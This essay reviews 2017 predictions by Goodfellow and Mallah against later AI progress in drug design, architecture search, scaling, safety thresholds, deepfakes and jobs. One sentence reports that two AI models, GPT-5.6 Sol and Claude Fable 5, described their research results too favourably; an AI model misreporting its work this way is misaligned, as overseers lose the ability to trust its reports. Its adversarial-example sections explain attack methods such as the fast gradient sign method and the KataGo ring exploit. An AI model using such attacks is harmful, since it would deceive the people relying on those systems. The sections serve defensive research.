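One could object that the child didn't start from nothing either. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution, which gives animals a great deal before they are born. On that view, it is fair to compare GPT-3's few examples with the child's, since pretraining stands in for what the child was born with. But somebody still has to pay for pretraining, which matters for Goodfellow's hope that AI would become "more democratic".

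He had named two barriers, data and computers, but his argument dealt only with data. Computing power is still very concentrated. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But anyone can download the connection strengths of open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that it led the open models on an independent index. The best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones. So access to AI has become far more democratic than in 2017, but people who download a model still depend on a few well-funded developers to train the next one.

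### Drugs

The drug work that Goodfellow and Mallah praised came from Insilico Medicine. *The cornucopia of meaningful leads* (2016), by Kadurin, Aliper and colleagues, used an adversarial autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. The adversarial part is a second network, as in a GAN, which pushes the codes towards a simple known distribution. A researcher can draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a plausible output.

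The team trained the model on 6,252 compounds that other scientists had tested on a line of breast cancer cells. The model received each compound's fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no answers about which chemical features are present, along with the concentration used. One unit in the model's internal code represented how strongly the compound slowed the cells' growth, so the team could ask for fingerprints of effective compounds. Goodfellow said such models could imagine new molecules, but this one produced only fingerprints. The researchers compared these fingerprints with 72 million known compounds in a public database and picked the closest matches as candidates.

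Goodfellow pointed out the main limitation, which is that a generative model given ten good molecules produces more like them, whereas a chemist wants a better one. Asking for a molecule that works at a low concentration helps a little, but the model has little basis for predictions outside the range of its data. The usual remedy is to add a search, in which a program proposes molecules, scores them for properties such as how tightly they should bind to a target, and shifts its proposals towards the high scorers. The results are only as good as the scoring, and no program can yet reliably predict what a molecule will do in a patient.

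Insilico used a search of this kind to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars and stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software also picked the drug's target, a protein called TNIK. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a trial of the drug in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received.

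The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects of some kind occurred in 70.6% of the placebo group and 72.2% to 83.3% of the treated groups, and liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The encouraging result was on a secondary measure, the amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (10.9 to 185.9, and −116.1 to 75.6). The result justifies a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the drug works, let alone that chemists could not have designed one as good.

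The wider record is similar. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), counted successes in 21 of 24 completed first-phase trials, which mainly test safety. This was better than the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which starts to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug designed by a generative model, and the "superhuman drug design" Goodfellow hoped for had not arrived, though AI may well have made the early stages faster.

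### Networks that design networks

Both guests described automated network design as already achieved in 2016. The Google Brain paper Goodfellow mentioned was Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A controller network generates another network's design layer by layer, including details such as the size and number of its filters. The program builds that network, trains it, and measures its accuracy on images not used in training. The controller receives this accuracy as its reward, so it becomes more likely to generate designs similar to the successful ones.

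Zoph and Le's program trained 12,800 networks this way, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. On a standard set of small photographs, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people. A newer human design reached 3.46% at about the same time. Mallah's remark that machine-made designs were superior "for certain types of problems" was just about fair, but the margin was tiny and the search took a lot of computing power.

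By 2026 researchers were testing AI on much more of the research process, with mixed results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and one coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best of 24 human experts on each problem with less than half the computing power.

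In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI instead challenged models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both described their results too favourably. Choosing good experiments on a given problem is evidently easier for these models than inventing a new method. Even so, progress so far makes the survey respondents' forecasts look far too long. They had expected it to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied, before machines could fully take over an AI researcher's job.

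### What they did not foresee

Neither guest anticipated the transformer, though nobody could reasonably have predicted its design. It appeared in June 2017, less than five months after the episode. Mallah had recommended recurrent networks, which process text step by step, for documents whose distant parts depend on each other, but the transformer soon replaced these networks.

The returns to scale were more predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, in proportion to

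*N*^(−0.076),

where *N* is the number of connection strengths, as long as data and computing power don't hold it back. Ten times as many connection strengths multiply the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. That sounds small, but it continued over many tenfold increases, and the larger models could do things the smaller ones could not. Goodfellow had credited growth in data and computing power with the success of convolutional networks, but he didn't extend that trend into the future, and expected progress to come from needing less data.

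The survey respondents missed it too, most clearly in mathematics. They estimated that AI would take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025, after nine and a half years, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with a best human score of 90. The respondents also estimated that AI would take 43.4 years, or until about 2059, to routinely prove new theorems worthy of the top journals and choose which theorems to prove. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s.

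## What did they say about safety and social harm, and how has it held up?

Goodfellow was excited about machine learning security, the study of how attackers can trick a learning system and how to stop them. He told Conn that this work offers "a concrete path" to studying some of the hard problems of controlling AI. Mallah's main remark on safety came near the end, when he wondered how general AI should become before developers apply every safety technique they know. The guests also discussed how AI that works as intended could cause harm through fake media and its effects on jobs.

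### Adversarial examples

Goodfellow gave the example of a picture that looks like a panda but that an object-recognition system labels a school bus. He had combined examples from two of his own papers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to a set of photographs, and AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". One of the photographs showed a school bus, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). The panda appeared a year after the first paper, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) got a different network to label it a gibbon. The mistake hardly affects his point, since an attacker can aim for almost any label.

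An adversarial example depends much more on the direction of the change to the image than on its size. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a small network got every altered image wrong. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

A linear model shows why. It multiplies each input by a connection strength, or weight, and adds up the results. Suppose an image has *n* = 10,000 inputs, the average size of a weight (ignoring its sign) is *m* = 0.01, and the attacker may change each input by at most *ε* = 0.02. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it shifts by

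*ε* × *m* × *n* = 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.

If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a gibbon, an increase from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only 0.02 if all the weights are about equally large.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. This gave them a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method:

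altered image = *x* + *ε* × sign(slope of the error with respect to *x*).

Backpropagation finds the slope of the error, as in training, but for each pixel instead of each connection strength. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The attack needs only one backward pass. With *ε* at a quarter of the full brightness range, one network misread 89.4% of altered digits, and its average confidence was 97.6%. The linear argument may not fully explain these weaknesses, though. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has struggled to fully understand why they exist.

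### Fooling a camera

The 2016 work that excited Goodfellow was *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. To test these attacks in the physical world, they printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and gave the cropped photos to a standard image classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of method and strength. At strength 16, the attack could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

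They compared the fast method with two that take many small steps. The basic iterative method moves away from the right label, while the least-likely-class method moves towards the label that the network considers least probable. The classifier's accuracy at strength 16 was:

| Attack | Altered images, original files | Altered images, photographed | Clean images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
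| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Images made with the fast method were almost as effective after being photographed. An attacker who could choose the picture did even better. When the team used only images that had already fooled the network confidently, its accuracy on the photos fell to 5.1%. The least-likely-class attack worked nearly every time on the original files, but photographing them undid 72% to 90% of its successes, depending on the attack's strength. The basic iterative attack held up better than that, but not as well as the fast method.

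Goodfellow told Conn that "we can control how" a system responds to such images. That goes further than these results, because the attack that survived best only pushes an image away from its correct label, and the one that chooses a new label mostly failed. His claim soon held up, however. Later in 2017, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues designed an attack that allowed for changes in angle and lighting, and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints.

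He also mentioned *Accessorize to a Crime*, in which Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They could alter the frames as much as they liked, but nothing else. The demonstration is striking, but the attack may not be realistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, pointed out that an intruder impersonating someone at a checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which would also fool the guard.

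### Is it a path to controlling AI?

Goodfellow argued for his claim more fully three weeks after the episode, in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), written with five colleagues. People who worry about AI safety usually think about systems far more intelligent than humans. Adversarial examples show that even simple systems behave in ways their designers don't intend, and researchers can study this behavior now.

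The history of defences supports him. The most obvious defence, adversarial training, adds altered images with the right labels to the training data. In the 2014 experiments it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. By 2017 Goodfellow and his co-authors at OpenAI had found that it worked partly because training had unintentionally flattened the network's response around the images. The attacker could no longer find a useful slope, but many of the mistakes were still there. An attacker could train a substitute network to imitate the defended one, find images that fooled the substitute, and use them on the original. The designers had specified exactly what they wanted and could measure it, but they still didn't get it, which ought to worry anyone who hopes to train a system towards a vaguer goal.

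Making systems more capable doesn't solve the problem either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), also co-written by Goodfellow, notes that even when a system is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce it to random guessing. The clearest example is in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't recognise the danger. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

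Go should be an easy place to fix such a weakness, because the attacker can only make legal moves and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then never won, but after retraining it won 92% of games, for 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.
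- The team ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other. A new attacker then won 81% of games against the final defender at a superhuman setting, using under 5% of its computing power.
- They replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, and ring attacks still beat it.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, the method that took Go programs past human players, also left them with a weakness that amateurs can see. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

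The main objection to Goodfellow's claim is that a classifier fooled by a small change to an image is a poor model of a system with the wrong goals. The classifier isn't trying to achieve anything, and it misreads a panda because an outsider has searched for a change that fools it, whereas a system with bad goals can go wrong without an attacker. Even with a perfect defence against altered images, developers would still have to work out which goals to give a system.

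The research also narrowed, which weakened the link. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow had meant small changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but that the best defences had only optimised the toy measure. When they tested the strongest known defence for handwritten digits on images with freely altered backgrounds and still-readable digits, its accuracy fell to zero. They also found no real crime that depended on a change nobody could see. In a footnote, Goodfellow defended the toy problem as basic research that might matter for security later.

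The best reply to the objection is that the attacker need not be a person. If developers train one network to score behaviour and a second to earn high scores, the second is searching for inputs that the first overrates, which is what an attacker does. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. So Goodfellow's path does lead to one control problem, keeping a learned measure of success accurate when a system is optimised against it, but not to the problem of choosing the right goal.

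Progress has also been slow. In a 2026 paper at a leading machine-learning conference, Rando and colleagues report that the problem of resisting small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that attacks on language models are even harder to define, prevent and measure, and that newer models resist typical attacks better but are barely more secure in the worst case.

### Where is the line?

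Mallah told Conn he was "slightly concerned" about how quickly systems were becoming more general. He asked at what point developers should "strictly implement all of the 200 different types of safety techniques", and said he didn't think AI had reached that point.

He had a real list in mind. On 2 January 2017 he had made his last edits to the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a map of the field for that month's Asilomar conference. It has some 220 headings in five main parts:

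- foundations, such as how to reason with limited time
- verification, which includes proving that software meets its specification
- validation, which covers giving a system good values and preventing side effects
- security, against both outsiders and misuse by operators
- control, meaning people's ability to oversee, correct and stop a system

An interactive version, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, shows how the topics connect.

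Nobody could have implemented all 200 in 2017. Some headings are open philosophical questions, such as how to weigh ethics in a possibly infinite universe, and Mallah wrote that the vast majority of the techniques were still exploratory. The map lists adversarial machine learning under security, as a defence against hostile or incompetent third parties, not under control. But Mallah linked it to resisting counterexamples, a topic he had filed under systems that game their own rewards, so he saw the same connection as Goodfellow.

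His view that AI had not reached the line was reasonable for systems that mostly did one task each, but he gave no test for telling when it had. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had treated the timing as more urgent in the institute's review of 2016. If human-level AI were eight years away, he said, "we should be freaking out right now". He wasn't predicting this, and he thought most people expected it to take thirty or fifty years. Eight years from that remark was December 2024. People still dispute what counts as human-level, but after AI's work in mathematics in 2026, eight years looks closer to right than thirty or fifty.

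Developers now use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards. They set at least one for each danger, rather than Mallah's single line. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), for example, treats that model as having reached a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. A higher threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

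OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something nearer to Mallah's general line on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

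perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because that can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. This is another case of Goodhart's law, this time affecting a safety rule. Measuring computing power instead wouldn't easily solve the problem. Kaplan wrote that most Claude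 models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order.

The plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies less on one number. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which responds directly to Mallah's worry about speed. Mallah had left open who would draw the line, and Amodei argues that it shouldn't be developers alone.

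### Fake media

Mallah expected the detection of fake news, audio, images and video to become important in 2017, and thought more researchers should work on it. He had seen a demonstration, he believed by Adobe, of software that could speak any typed sentence in a chosen person's voice. He was right about the danger, but detection has proved a weak defence. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Their scores on a standard performance measure were 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic experts.

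One reason for this is that a GAN's discriminator is itself a detector of fakes, so anyone with a good detector can train a generator against it to make better fakes. Also, when fakes are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be false. Suppose 1% of videos are fake and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both real and fake videos. Among 10,000 videos, it flags 95 fakes and 495 real ones, so 84% of its warnings are false.

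Many companies therefore add a signed record of origin or a hidden watermark when they create a file. These help only if platforms keep and display them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a signed record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real.

Goodfellow thought better policies could achieve a lot without better AI. He said email filters can recognise spam without understanding the message, because clues such as the sender are often enough. Social networks, he suggested, could likewise put warning labels on websites known for false stories. Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested this idea in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022) by encouraging a random group of Americans to install a browser extension that rates news sites. On average, the extension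 didn't measurably improve what people read or reduce their false beliefs, although the heaviest readers of unreliable sites did shift towards better ones. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users.

### Jobs

Goodfellow worried most that automating work done by millions of people would create "very many losers and a small number of winners who really win big", and Mallah agreed. Neither gave a date. A month earlier, Aguirre had guessed that robots might be able to replace most industrial workers in five or fifteen years, and that it probably wouldn't take fifty. Robots were still unable to do so after five years.

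The strongest early evidence of harm concerns young office workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for shocks that hit whole firms, so a bad year at technology companies doesn't easily explain it, though other causes could contribute.

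In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay, and averages across existing workers would barely show it. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the study's data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

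Both studies measure jobs and pay, but Goodfellow was at least as concerned about who would own the gains. Automation can concentrate wealth without reducing employment if profits grow faster than wages. He hoped society would find a way to share the benefits broadly, but he didn't propose one.
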